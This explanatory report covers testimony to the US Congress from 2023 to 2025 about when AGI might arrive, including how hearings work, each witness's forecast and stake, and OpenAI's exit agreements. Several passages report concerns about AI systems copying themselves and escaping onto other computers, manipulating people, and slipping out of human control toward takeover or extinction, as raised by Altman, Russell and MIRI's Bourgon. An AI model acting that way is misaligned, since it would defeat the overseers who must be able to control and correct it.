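# Insider and Whistleblower Testimony to Congress on AGI Timelines, 2023–2025

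## What AGI timelines are and how Congress hears testimony

Between 2023 and 2025, people who had worked at, led or sat on the boards of major AI companies told the US Congress that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as a human across most tasks, might be only a few years away. An AGI timeline is an estimate of when that will happen. At the end of a Senate hearing on September 17, 2024, Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut told four witnesses that he would not make them predict when AI would be as smart as people, but invited anyone who wanted to try. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) records three replies. A former OpenAI researcher gave odds, a former Meta employee thought the answer might not matter much to a legislator, and a former Google scientist did not know what human-level intelligence would mean for a machine.

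Those answers do not line up, partly because the speakers did not mean the same thing by AGI.

### What counts as AGI

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a demanding test. The systems have to work on their own, and they have to beat people at most paid work, so a brilliant system that needs a person at its elbow does not qualify. William Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff, explained the phrase to senators in his *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) as systems that could act on their own over long periods and do most jobs that humans can do. (That is slightly easier than the charter's version, since doing a job is less than outperforming the people who do it.)

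Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, defined AGI more loosely in her *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), as AI "that is roughly as smart as a human". This definition omits autonomy and paid work, and each listener has to decide what "smart" covers.

The choice of definition can move a forecast by years. OpenAI announced a model called o1 a few days before the hearing, and Saunders told the senators that it had gone from failing to qualify for an international computer science competition to winning a gold medal. A listener who takes "as smart as a human" to mean as good as a well-trained human at hard intellectual problems would conclude that AGI was more or less arriving that month. Saunders, who used the charter's definition, still saw "significant gaps to close" and put the earliest plausible date three years off, in 2027.

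Toner thinks the search for a perfect definition of AGI derails policy debate. She considers it more important for policy now that billions of dollars and thousands of very able people are going into building machines that can do more and more of what only humans could do, and that the effort seems to be working. That position is fair for someone drafting a transparency rule, but it is less useful to anyone who wants to check a forecast afterwards, because a predicted date can't be shown to be wrong unless people agree on what event was predicted.

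OpenAI did not make AGI timelines easier to check. In July 2024 Fortune (2024) described the company's new five-level scale of progress, which includes human-level problem solving (level 2), agents that take actions (level 3), AI that aids invention (level 4) and AI that can do the work of an organization (level 5). The scale does not mention AGI, and Fortune could not tell whether the company would claim AGI at level 4, level 5 or some later level. In October 2025, after the main hearings, a large group that included Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus proposed a definition meant to be measurable. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64*, their paper calls the term a "constantly moving goalpost".

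Two related terms describe AI more capable than AGI. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything. Toner describes it as a system far smarter or more capable than any human, while OpenAI, according to Fortune, has spoken of one more intelligent than all humans combined. Anthropic, a rival developer, prefers the term "powerful AI", which it likens to "a country of geniuses in a data center". Because that means many exceptional minds at once, a witness who predicts powerful AI for a given year is making a bolder claim than one who predicts Toner's AGI for the same year.

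### Three statements that sound alike

Even with the definition settled, witnesses made claims of very different strength about timing, and listeners tended to hear them all as predictions.

Saunders testified that it was "plausible" that someone could build AGI "in as little as three years", which is the early end of a range. The statement gives no probability, so a person could honestly make it whether they put the odds at one in twenty or one in two. If 2027 ends without AGI, that will not show that Saunders was mistaken.

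A forecast commits the speaker to more when it gives a probability and a date. When Blumenthal opened the floor, Saunders said there was at least a 10% chance, within about three years, of something that could be catastrophically dangerous. This forecast is about a dangerous system rather than AGI, and the two may not arrive together. If the chance were the same every year, 10% over three years would mean about 3.5% a year, and the cumulative chance would take about twenty years to reach 50%. Saunders plainly expected it sooner, since he added that if it was not three years it would be five or ten, but nobody could have worked that out from the 10% alone. A single forecast of this kind is also hard to judge afterwards, because a forecaster who says 10% expects nothing to happen nine times out of ten.

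OpenAI's charter makes a conditional promise in the same form. If a safety-minded project comes close to AGI first, the company commits to stop competing with it and start assisting it. The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. A probability estimate would therefore decide what the company does, a more direct consequence than any figure in the hearing had.

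In her best-known sentence on timing, Toner wrote that many of the scientists and engineers at these companies see AGI as achievable within 10 or 20 years, and some in as little as one to three. She was reporting their beliefs, so her statement is true if they hold them, whether or not AGI ever comes. Toner said that she herself did not know how long there was to prepare. The employees' belief is still some evidence, since they see unreleased work and have staked their careers on that belief. But Toner did not say how many people "some" meant, and people who expect AGI soon are presumably more likely to take jobs at companies trying to build it.

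Others soon dropped the witnesses' hedges. In his opening statement that afternoon, before any witness had spoken, Blumenthal said that "one to three years has been the latest prediction". This seems to be the view that Toner attributed only to "some" insiders. The next month Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, cited the hearing in an essay for TIME and called AGI "an impending reality", a stronger claim than any of the witnesses had made.

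### How a hearing works

Witnesses testify only by invitation, and in both chambers the chair's party picks most of them. In the Senate, staff identify and often interview possible witnesses, and the chair then sends a formal letter, according to *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a guide by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. Committees generally try to have a range of views, but they may invite people who hold only one. The minority party can insist on a day of its own witnesses but seldom does, because the two sides usually settle the list informally. The House works in much the same way. *House Committee Hearings* (2025), also by the Congressional Research Service, explains that the majority controls the scheduling and normally invites some minority witnesses after negotiation.

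Witnesses submit written testimony before the hearing, at least a day ahead in the Senate, and then read a shortened version aloud. This is probably how Blumenthal was able to mention a one-to-three-year timeline before Toner spoke. The written statement is usually the better source for what a witness meant, since it is longer and the witness had time to choose the words.

Members then question the witnesses. House rules give each member five minutes per witness, though *House Rules Which Govern the Committee Hearing Process*, a guide to those rules, notes that in practice members get five minutes for the whole panel. The Senate has no such rule, but several of its committees have adopted limits, and Blumenthal ran five-minute rounds in 2024. With four witnesses, five minutes leaves little time to ask what "plausible" means. The question about timing came up only after the other senators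 had taken their turns and Blumenthal was using the remaining time.

The Congressional Research Service notes in a companion guide on testimony that committee staff often draft the questions, so a sharp technical question may reflect a member's staff more than the member. After the hearing, senators often send further written questions, known as questions for the record. These have no five-minute limit, which makes them a good way to get a witness to commit to a date or a definition.

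Witnesses at legislative hearings rarely take an oath. Blumenthal did swear in his panel, but an oath offers less assurance about a forecast for 2027 than about an account of a meeting, because a witness making a forecast can lie only about what they believe.

*Hearings in the U.S. Senate*, a 2010 Congressional Research Service guide, lists several benefits of hearings, including informing senators and the public, drawing attention to an issue and building a public record. Hearing procedures are not designed to test predictions, and a hearing on AGI can provide all of these benefits without anyone establishing whether the witnesses are right.

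### Which committees heard it

Much of the early testimony went to the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, which was already focused on technology companies when chatbots became a political subject. Senator Patrick Leahy chose Al Franken to lead the new subcommittee in 2011, and Franken planned to spend much of its time on how companies such as Facebook and Google collect and use personal information, as Neely reported in *Franken to head new subcommittee on online privacy* (2011). Its remit, as described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Privacy, Technology and the Law*, centers on what private companies do with commercial data.

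It also had two senators who wanted a bill, Blumenthal, then the chair, and Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican. They had drafted a framework that would license high-risk AI development and set up an independent oversight body, and they wanted witnesses who could speak to it. The Armed Services committees were free to call the same people. The most likely reason they did not lead is that members first saw AI as a sequel to social media, a matter of consumer products and corporate promises. Blumenthal drew that comparison in 2024, warning against repeating the "too little too late" of social media.

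On September 19, 2023, a Senate homeland security subcommittee also held a hearing on threats to national security, published as the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023). Its witnesses included the policy researchers Jeff Alstott and Dewey Murdick. Some of what security committees hear is not public. Any House committee can vote to close a hearing on national security grounds and to close one further day. Armed Services, Homeland Security and Intelligence can close up to five further days in a row, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025). The public record may therefore understate what security-minded legislators (members who sit on defense, intelligence, homeland security or China committees, or who treat AI mainly as a security matter) had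 heard about AGI, and there is no way to tell by how much.

In the spring of 2025 the subject spread to hearings on energy, trade secrets and competition with China. The subcommittee chairs also changed, so different people now draw up the witness lists. POPVOX, which tracks Congress, now lists Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee as chair of the privacy and technology subcommittee and Hawley as chair of the one on crime and counterterrorism.

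### Who testifies, and what they stand to gain

Who is speaking matters more than usual because there is little other basis for judging the testimony. Toner told the subcommittee that there is no agreed scientific method for measuring how fast AI is moving toward AGI, and no neutral way to decide between experts who disagree. Hawley looked instead at witnesses' financial interests. Executives who testified, he observed, "always seem to have a very significant financial interest" in what they said, and the insiders in front of him did not have quite the same one. That distinction is fair, but each kind of witness has some stake.

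Former employees know how a company behaves in private, including which safety tests it rushed, how well it guards its models, and what colleagues say to each other about the next few years. But their knowledge becomes dated after they leave. Saunders resigned in February 2024, and the most striking evidence of progress he gave seven months later was o1, which OpenAI had already announced publicly. Speaking out can cost former employees money, since OpenAI had tied departing staff's equity to a promise not to criticize the company. But those who resigned over safety look wiser if the danger is close, and they are not a representative sample of the staff. Some are whistleblowers in the ordinary sense, meaning insiders who disclose wrongdoing or danger, though the law usually protects only those who report suspected violations of law.

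Toner, a former OpenAI board member, could describe what the company's leaders told the board and how internal checks held up "when money is on the line". But she was reporting the engineers' expectations secondhand, and she answered Hawley only as far as her confidentiality obligations allowed. She also had a reputation at stake, because she had left the board after its failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023.

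Serving executives know the most, because they have seen unreleased models and know next year's budget. In an open letter that Saunders attached to his testimony, current and former employees wrote that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do and have only weak obligations to share it. Executives' forecasts are awkward to discount because their incentives conflict. Forecasting a short timeline can help them raise money and recruit. This lends some support to the suspicion, which Toner described as common in public and policy debate, that talk of AGI is a marketing ploy. But a short and frightening timeline also invites regulation, which an executive interested only in profit would presumably rather avoid.

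Outside scientists, such as Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, can explain what the published research supports and have no employer's product to defend. They usually cannot see unreleased systems, so they may know less than a junior engineer at OpenAI about what is coming next year. They also have a stake in research funding and in their standing in a long-running argument in which many took a side years ago.

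House rules require nongovernmental witnesses to disclose related federal grants and contracts, related payments from foreign governments, and any role as a director, officer or adviser of an organization with an interest in the subject. The rules do not require them to disclose shares in an AI company, though these may be a former employee's largest interest.

The categories also overlap, and the official labels can obscure this. The Senate Judiciary Committee's web page for the September hearing, *Oversight of AI* (2024), lists Margaret Mitchell as a former Google scientist, although she then worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and appeared in a personal capacity. It lists Toner under her university post, with no mention of OpenAI.

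## The 2023 Senate hearings and closed forums with company leaders and scientists

Congress heard estimates of when AGI might arrive before the former employees testified in September 2024. During 2023, senators heard from the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, three prominent professors and Meta's chief AI scientist, and held a series of private forums. The most precise forecast they received was about biological weapons rather than AGI. Estimates for AGI ranged from a few years to fifty.

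### Altman asks for a license

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to Blumenthal's subcommittee on May 16, 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT's release. He testified alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of the dominant approach to AI. Thirteen senators attended, including several who were not on the subcommittee.

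In the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The exchange might have produced a forecast, but he then suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which Blumenthal called his own biggest nightmare.

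Asked about jobs, Altman said that GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, was a tool, not a creature, and was good at tasks rather than whole jobs. He expected some jobs to disappear and better ones to be created. Marcus pointed out that employment was not Altman's worst fear, and that Altman still had not told the senators what was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He said this could happen in many ways, and that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong".

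When Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked each witness for two or three concrete rules, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could revoke licenses. Models would have to pass safety tests before release, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers, and independent experts would audit the results. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked where to set the threshold for licensing. Altman said the easiest measure would be the amount of computing power that goes into a model, but he preferred a threshold based on what the model can do, such as changing a person's beliefs or behavior or helping to create new biological agents.

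Altman wanted the license for systems that did not yet exist. Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii doubted that labeling fake images called for a whole licensing scheme, and Altman agreed. He told her that the reason for licensing was the approach of AGI, but said that "this may take a long time" and that he was not sure. Near the end of the hearing, he urged senators to spend time on the challenges of more capable systems, which were "maybe not super far" away. The two remarks are compatible, since the first is about AGI and the second is about anything better than GPT-4, but neither gives a date. His firmest statement about the future was that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months.

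This vagueness about timing does little harm to a licensing proposal, because a capability threshold applies whenever a system reaches it. But it left senators to make their own estimates. Blumenthal, who had talked with Altman in private, replied that the danger from more capable systems might be closer than many people appreciate. He may have been drawing on those conversations, since the public testimony included little about when such systems would arrive.

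### Fifty years away, and the same rules

Marcus gave the longest estimate at these hearings. He told the senators that AGI was not that close, despite the media hype, and offered a figure of fifty years, though his wording ("Maybe let's say it's 50 years") suggests a placeholder more than a forecast. When Blumenthal asked how soon machines might become self-aware or improve themselves, Marcus said he had no idea about the first and that the second could take two years or twenty, because researchers had not yet invented some of the basic methods.

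He based this on the weaknesses of the systems of 2023, which were unreliable, planned badly and had limited reasoning. He predicted that people would laugh at them in twenty years. These weaknesses don't show how long it will take to fix them, so they fit AGI in ten years about as well as AGI in fifty. They do explain why he objected to simply building bigger models. If the missing pieces are ideas, there is no trend from which to estimate when AGI will arrive.

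Despite his doubts about AGI, Marcus asked for a safety review before wide release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration runs for drugs, and for a monitoring agency with the power to recall products. He had also signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on systems more advanced than GPT-4, though he told Hawley that he took it "spiritually, not literally". He worried about what happens when a company gives an unreliable system to 100 million people, which can cause harm regardless of when AGI arrives. One chatbot had accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a nonexistent newspaper article.

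The witness who thought AGI might be fifty years off and the witness who was trying to build it both wanted a licensing agency. Montgomery of IBM, which offered no forecast about AGI, disagreed. She favored rules for risky uses of AI over rules for the technology itself, and when Senator Lindsey Graham of South Carolina asked whether there should be a new agency, she said she didn't think so. Graham could not understand how anyone could say that about perhaps the most transformative technology ever. Montgomery later told Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey that she could imagine the need for an agency. A senator could therefore leave the May hearing in favor of an agency without believing in short timelines, which makes it harder to attribute the proposals that followed to that belief.

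### Amodei's two to three years

Ten weeks later, on July 25, the subcommittee heard a forecast that included a date. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, testified with Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. It was the Judiciary Committee's fifth AI hearing of the year, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's client note *The Future is Here* (2023). The transcript, another volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), lists only five senators as present.

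In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.*, Amodei (2023) grouped the risks of AI by how soon they might arise. Bias, privacy problems and misinformation were already present. He most wanted senators to consider the medium-term risk that, in two to three years, AI might be good enough at science and engineering for people to cause large-scale destruction with it, above all through biology. The long-term risk was losing control of highly autonomous systems, for which he gave no date.

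Part of his evidence was a study that Anthropic had run with biosecurity experts over the previous six months. Some steps in making a biological weapon can't be found on Google or in textbooks and require rare expertise, which has helped keep people safe. In the study, the AI models of mid-2023 could supply some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably".

The rest was extrapolation. Amodei told the senators that the power of an AI system is roughly the product of the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips, and the effectiveness of the algorithms. The number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Amodei did not multiply these figures, but together they imply annual growth of between about 5.7 times (2 × 1.4 × 2) and 20 times (5 × 2 × 2). That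 amounts to a factor of between 32 and 400 over two years, and between about 180 and 8,000 over three. Amodei had helped to document the trend at OpenAI in 2018, and said that he had seen it hold many times since.

These large numbers measure what goes into a model, but they do not show how much more training a model that knows some of the missing steps would need to learn them all. A hundredfold increase might or might not be enough. Amodei called his forecast "a straightforward extrapolation", which is a fair description of the growth in chips but a generous one of the prediction about biology. The senators could not check the study because he described it only in coarse terms and offered the details in private briefings. Such caution is sensible with information about weapons, but it kept the best evidence for the hearing's most alarming claim out of the public record.

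The claim was also more hedged than listeners tended to notice. Amodei forecast a "substantial risk", without a percentage, and made it conditional on a lack of safeguards. If companies did add safeguards, an absence of attacks would not show that he had been wrong. Someone who knows every step also still needs materials and the ability to carry out the work. Near the end of the hearing, Hawley asked what Congress should do right away. Amodei said that he would target 2025 or 2026 for the danger, with "maybe even some chance of 2024". That period is now almost over.

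Amodei gave no date for AGI and did not use the term. His closest equivalent was "truly autonomous" AI, which he expected to take longer than the biological risks, but perhaps not much longer. When Hawley asked how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect the supply of chips, Amodei answered that moving chip production to the United States looked likely to take five to seven years. He put the frightening applications two to three years away, and autonomous AI maybe not much further. If both estimates were right, the new factories would come too late for the period that worried him.

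It is fair to ask how far to trust a chief executive on this, and Hawley used much of his first round to ask who owned Anthropic. Press reports said Google had paid $300 million for a stake of at least 10%, which Amodei said sounded broadly correct. Amodei's motives are not clear from his requests to Congress. He wanted every new model to pass safety tests before release, and he conceded in writing that this might slow AI development substantially and that the slowdown might be necessary. His requests for controls on chips and on the open release of large models would have burdened Anthropic less, since such controls mostly affect rivals.

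### Why Bengio shortened his estimate

Bengio testified as an academic. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. He spoke of "human-level" AI, meaning systems at least comparable to people on most cognitive tasks, which is close to what most witnesses meant by AGI. He had once thought it was a few decades to a century away, but in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) he revised his estimate to between a few years and a couple of decades.

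He changed his estimate because ChatGPT and its rivals had surprised him. He wrote that their scientific method was not revolutionary, but he had not expected it to become so much more capable with large amounts of data and computing power. The resulting systems could be hard to tell from a person in a text chat, a milestone for AI that Alan Turing had proposed in 1950. If more computing could achieve that much, presumably less work remained than he had thought.

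Bengio thought AGI would require more than additional computing power. He believed researchers had mostly worked out the principles of intuitive intelligence but were still missing something to do with reasoning, and his own research led him to think a breakthrough might be close. He reported that Hinton believed the necessary ingredients were probably already known. If so, AGI is a matter of building larger systems, and calculations like Amodei's can roughly estimate when it will arrive. But if an idea is missing, the date depends on when somebody has it, which could be next year or in twenty years. Bengio's wide range of dates makes sense on that view.

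Bengio's change of mind counts as evidence, because few people have less to gain from announcing that their life's work may be dangerous. He was also admitting that he and many colleagues had badly misjudged how fast their field was moving, and experts who were wrong by decades in one direction may be wrong in the other next time. Bengio seems to have taken that possibility seriously, since he kept his range wide. He focused on the short end because of the harm that could come from being unprepared. If human-level AI came within five years, he argued, scientists, regulators and international bodies would most likely not be ready.

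He also explained why AI would probably not stop at the human level. Digital systems can take in many sources at once across connected machines, and he noted that ChatGPT had absorbed in a few months as much text as a person could read in tens of thousands of lifetimes. Programs are also easy to copy and do not age. These are good reasons to expect some advantage over people, but they don't show how large it would be. In answer to a question about countermeasures, he told Blumenthal that, by his calculations, the right regulation might cut the probability of a rogue AI by a factor of 100. This was his least supported figure, because he gave neither the calculation nor the starting probability.

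### Russell's argument without a date

Russell used the strictest definition of AGI at either hearing: machines that match or exceed human capabilities "in every relevant dimension". He said many researchers now saw AGI on the horizon. He thought large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, were not AGI but were a piece of the puzzle, and that nobody was yet sure of its shape or where it fitted. He did not name a year in his remarks.

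In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) asked how people could keep power forever over entities that will "eventually" become more powerful than they are. Anyone who accepts the word "eventually" has to solve that problem at some point, and what matters most is solving it before such machines arrive. Russell thought that the field had made a poor start. Turing had warned in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control once they outstripped human powers, and Russell compared the response to humanity sending an out-of-office reply to aliens who had emailed to announce their arrival.

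Russell traced the problem to the objectives AI systems pursue. Engineers had set social media algorithms to maximize clicks, he said, and the algorithms learned to do it by manipulating people. With language models, he said, the designers do not even know what the objectives are. He therefore wanted to require developers to take a system off the market if it broke into other computers, copied itself or helped terrorists build biological weapons, until they could show that this would never happen again. That penalty would give companies a strong reason to find out how their own products work.

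Russell's evidence about the speed of progress was financial. He estimated that AGI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion, which he called "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward". He had also seen figures of roughly $10 billion a month going into AGI startups, which he put at about ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation. Spending on that scale makes progress more likely and shows what investors hope for, but it doesn't show whether or when they will get AGI.

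Blumenthal liked another example from Russell's written testimony. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Blumenthal took this to show that people keep underestimating human ingenuity. The example supports the narrower claim that an eminent expert's "never" is weak evidence. Physicists discovered nuclear fission within the decade, but they have been working on fusion power since the 1950s, and the Rutherford story doesn't show which of the two AGI resembles.

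### What the senators did with the forecasts

Blumenthal had read the written testimony in advance, but he shortened its timeline in his opening statement. He said that a number of the witnesses put the most severe biological dangers two years away, and that it might be less. Amodei had written two to three years, and had called it a risk. Blumenthal went further in the second round of questions, when he said he thought all three witnesses agreed that superhuman AI was not decades away and was "perhaps just a couple of years away", although none of them had said that at the hearing.

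Bengio corrected Blumenthal most plainly. He said there was a lot of uncertainty and that it could take a few years or a couple of decades, because nobody can predict research. Amodei said that truly autonomous models were further off than the biological risks, and spent most of his answer on the need to measure both. Russell did not address the date. Blumenthal treated Toner's testimony in much the same way fourteen months later.

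The other senators mostly asked about existing problems. Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota asked about faked election material and phone scams. She invoked the short timeline once, when Russell described three years of fruitless negotiation with a social media company over access to its data: "We don't really have 3 years to spare on AI, it sounds like". Blackburn asked about privacy and songwriters. Hawley asked about Google, Taiwan and workers in Kenya who had screened violent and abusive text for ChatGPT for very low pay. His nightmare was a world in which two or three corporations control AI and become governments unto themselves, which could happen even without AGI.

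No senator at either hearing asked a witness when AGI would arrive. Blumenthal came closest when he asked Marcus about self-aware machines. At the July hearing he remarked that nothing focuses the attention of Congress like an election, which may help explain why, since the 2024 election had a fixed date. *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, a press release his office issued the day after that hearing, starts its account of his questions with election security.

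Blumenthal, who also sat on the Armed Services Committee, asked which countries were closest to the United States in AI. Russell named Britain first, largely because of DeepMind, Google's London laboratory. He had been in China a month earlier and thought that people had slightly overstated the threat from there. He said Chinese developers had mostly built copies of American systems that were much worse than the originals, and were strongest in surveillance. He had attended an event for the country's top fifty AI startups and estimated that about forty of them sold mainly to state security. He added that the intent to lead the world was "definitely there", as was the public money. None of the senators pursued his assessment, though it might have partly reassured any who feared that safety rules would hand the lead to China.

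### What the Intelligence Committee heard from Meta

LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award and by then Meta's chief AI scientist, testified to the Senate Intelligence Committee on September 19, 2023. The committee's official transcript, *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2023), shows that fourteen senators were present and that the chairman, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, welcomed LeCun first among the witnesses. LeCun was an insider who also held an academic post. In *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), he also introduced himself as a New York University professor and a co-founder of Meta's research laboratory.

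NYU's *Testimony at the U.S. Senate* quotes LeCun supporting the "rapid and free exchange" of ideas, publications, code and trained models. Two months earlier, Bengio had told the Judiciary subcommittee that governments should stop companies from releasing more large pretrained models, and Amodei had warned that developers who release models this way can no longer monitor their users or change how the models behave. Blumenthal and Hawley had already written to Meta about LLaMA, which it had released to the public. Akin Gump's *Senate Intelligence Committee Holds AI Hearing* (2023) reports that LeCun, although he favored openness, also stressed that governments should work together on common standards for AI.

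In his July testimony, Bengio said that LeCun and Hinton shared his new estimate that human-level AI was between a few years and a couple of decades away. He also said LeCun agreed with him that something was still missing in AI's reasoning. This is Bengio's account of a colleague's opinion, so it deserves some caution, but it need not conflict with LeCun's reputation as the insider who thinks AGI is not near. Someone who expects human-level AI in fifteen or twenty years falls within Bengio's range and can still truthfully say that AGI is not near. The belief that something is missing would also make releasing models openly look safer, because a model that cannot reason well is less dangerous to give away.

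Press coverage of the hearing mostly concerned AI that already existed. Axios' *Senate Intel gets in on the AI conversation* (2023) reported that Warner opened with the threat of realistic fakes from foreign governments, and that the discussion ranged from watermarks to export controls and the liability of online platforms. The other witnesses were Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, and Benjamin Jensen, who taught at the Marine Corps University. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Intel Hears AI Development Workforce Strategies*, Jensen called for reliable access to data centers so that the military and the intelligence agencies can keep retraining their models against adversaries, a practical near-term recommendation that does not depend on AGI arriving.

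Members of the security committees had other sources of information on AI. In May, Blumenthal had told Altman's panel that classified briefings on AI "have abounded" in the Armed Services Committee and that the threats from adversaries were real and urgent. He did not say whether anyone in those briefings had discussed AGI.

### The doomsday forum

Two of the senators at LeCun's hearing, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and Mike Rounds of South Dakota, were also hosting a series of closed discussions called AI Insight Forums with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and Todd Young of Indiana. The eighth forum, on December 6, 2023, was about "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend it to have. The hosts asked each participant for a written statement of up to five pages.

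Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, argued explicitly to the senators that AI could cause human extinction. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. Bourgon began by writing that forecasting technical progress is notoriously difficult, but that a growing number of researchers, including some at the leading laboratories, thought human-level AI increasingly likely within a decade and possible within a few years. Toner's 2024 statement on timing took the same form.

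Bourgon next argued that AI would not stop at the human level. When scientists automate a task such as chess, he said, machines soon surpass people and stay ahead, and he expected the same of advancing science, persuading others and planning how to gain power. Chess is a convenient example because it has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can practice against itself any number of times. AI can't practice gaining power in the real world this way, so progress there might be slower, but that is no reason to expect it to stop.

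On the problem of control, Bourgon said that developers grow these systems more than they build them, and that the systems contain trillions of numbers nobody can read. MIRI judged that researchers were nowhere near solving alignment and that the work might take generations. It considered extinction the most likely outcome if smarter-than-human AI arrived before alignment was solved.

This last step most needs defending. Not knowing how a system works would ordinarily leave many outcomes possible, including good ones, but Bourgon claimed to know which was most likely. He argued by analogy that humans have driven many other species to extinction without hating them, because human goals conflicted with what those species needed. The analogy depends on AI systems having goals of their own and pursuing them as persistently as people do. In 2023 nobody could demonstrate whether they would.

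His first request, for a government office that could license the most advanced AI development, was close to Altman's. He also asked for a registry of advanced chips and an international coalition whose members would not build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. MIRI is at the pessimistic end of the field, and its statement doesn't represent the views of everyone at the forum. But by the end of 2023, the four senators leading the Senate's work on AI had received the extinction argument in writing from a participant they had invited.

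### What Congress wrote down

Blumenthal and Hawley introduced the first bill to come out of these hearings, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, before Amodei testified on July 25. The bill was meant to make clear that AI companies could not use the law that shields online platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. Hawley had raised the idea with Altman's panel in May, asking, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" Marcus objected that litigation can take a decade or more. Lawsuits also provide a remedy only after harm has occurred, so they are better suited to a false medical answer than to a pandemic.

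In September 2023 the two senators published their framework for a wider law. Companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or AI for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition, would have to register with an independent oversight body. To keep a license, they would have to test models before release and report serious failures. The framework, which did not mention AGI, also called for legal liability, limits on the transfer of advanced AI to adversaries, transparency, and protections for consumers and children.

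Much of the agenda that Amodei, Bengio and Russell supported in July was in place before they spoke. In his opening statement that day, Blumenthal listed licensing for high-risk development, outside testing, disclosure, and limits on AI in elections and nuclear warfare as points on which he saw a bipartisan consensus forming. The licensing idea more likely came from the May hearing, where Graham proposed an agency that could grant and revoke licenses, and Altman agreed at once. The July forecasts gave Blumenthal a reason to hurry, and he closed the July hearing by saying that there was "no time to waste".

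Schumer's group addressed AGI by name in the national security section of its AI policy roadmap, published in May 2024. The four senators acknowledged considerable uncertainty about whether general-purpose systems would reach AGI, and noted that there was no wide agreement on what the term means or what would count as reaching it. They encouraged the relevant committees to work with experts to define AGI better, to assess how likely it was and how serious the risks would be, and to develop a policy based on that assessment. The passage set no deadline for this work and gave no estimate of when AGI might arrive.

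## OpenAI's exit agreements and the campaign for whistleblower protection

When Schumer's group published its roadmap in May 2024, some of the people best placed to tell senators how close AGI was had signed contracts that barred them from criticizing OpenAI. The company released most of them from that restriction by the end of the month. In September, a former researcher and a former director of OpenAI testified under oath, and both asked Congress to give legal protection to people still at the company.

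### The board dispute and the resignations

OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to quit, and Altman returned within five days. Toner, one of the four directors who had voted to remove him, lost her seat. The board did not publicly accuse Altman of any specific safety failure, so the dispute is poor evidence about AGI. But OpenAI had given its nonprofit board the power to overrule the commercial business, and employees had now seen the board use that power unsuccessfully.

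Saunders resigned three months later because, he told senators, he had lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI by itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on the company's governance team, left in April 2024. In mid-May Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike resigned within hours of each other. They had led the Superalignment team, which worked on ways to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI then dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Saunders said the team's leaders and many key researchers left after struggling to get the resources they needed.

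Short timelines probably made resignation more likely, because a shortage of computing power this year matters much more to someone who thinks AGI may be three years away than to someone who thinks it is thirty years away. But a researcher could resign over such a shortage without expecting AGI soon.

### What silence was worth

OpenAI's exit agreement put at risk pay that departing employees had already earned, whereas a typical severance deal offers extra money in return for silence. Much of OpenAI employees' pay came as equity, a stake in the company's future profits that becomes the employee's own ("vests") over several years. People who refused to sign when they left, or who signed and later criticized the company, could lose even their vested equity. The promise not to criticize OpenAI lasted for life, and signers were not supposed to reveal that it existed.

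Kokotajlo refused to sign. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. (They campaign for stronger whistleblower law, but nobody seriously disputes that the sum was large.)

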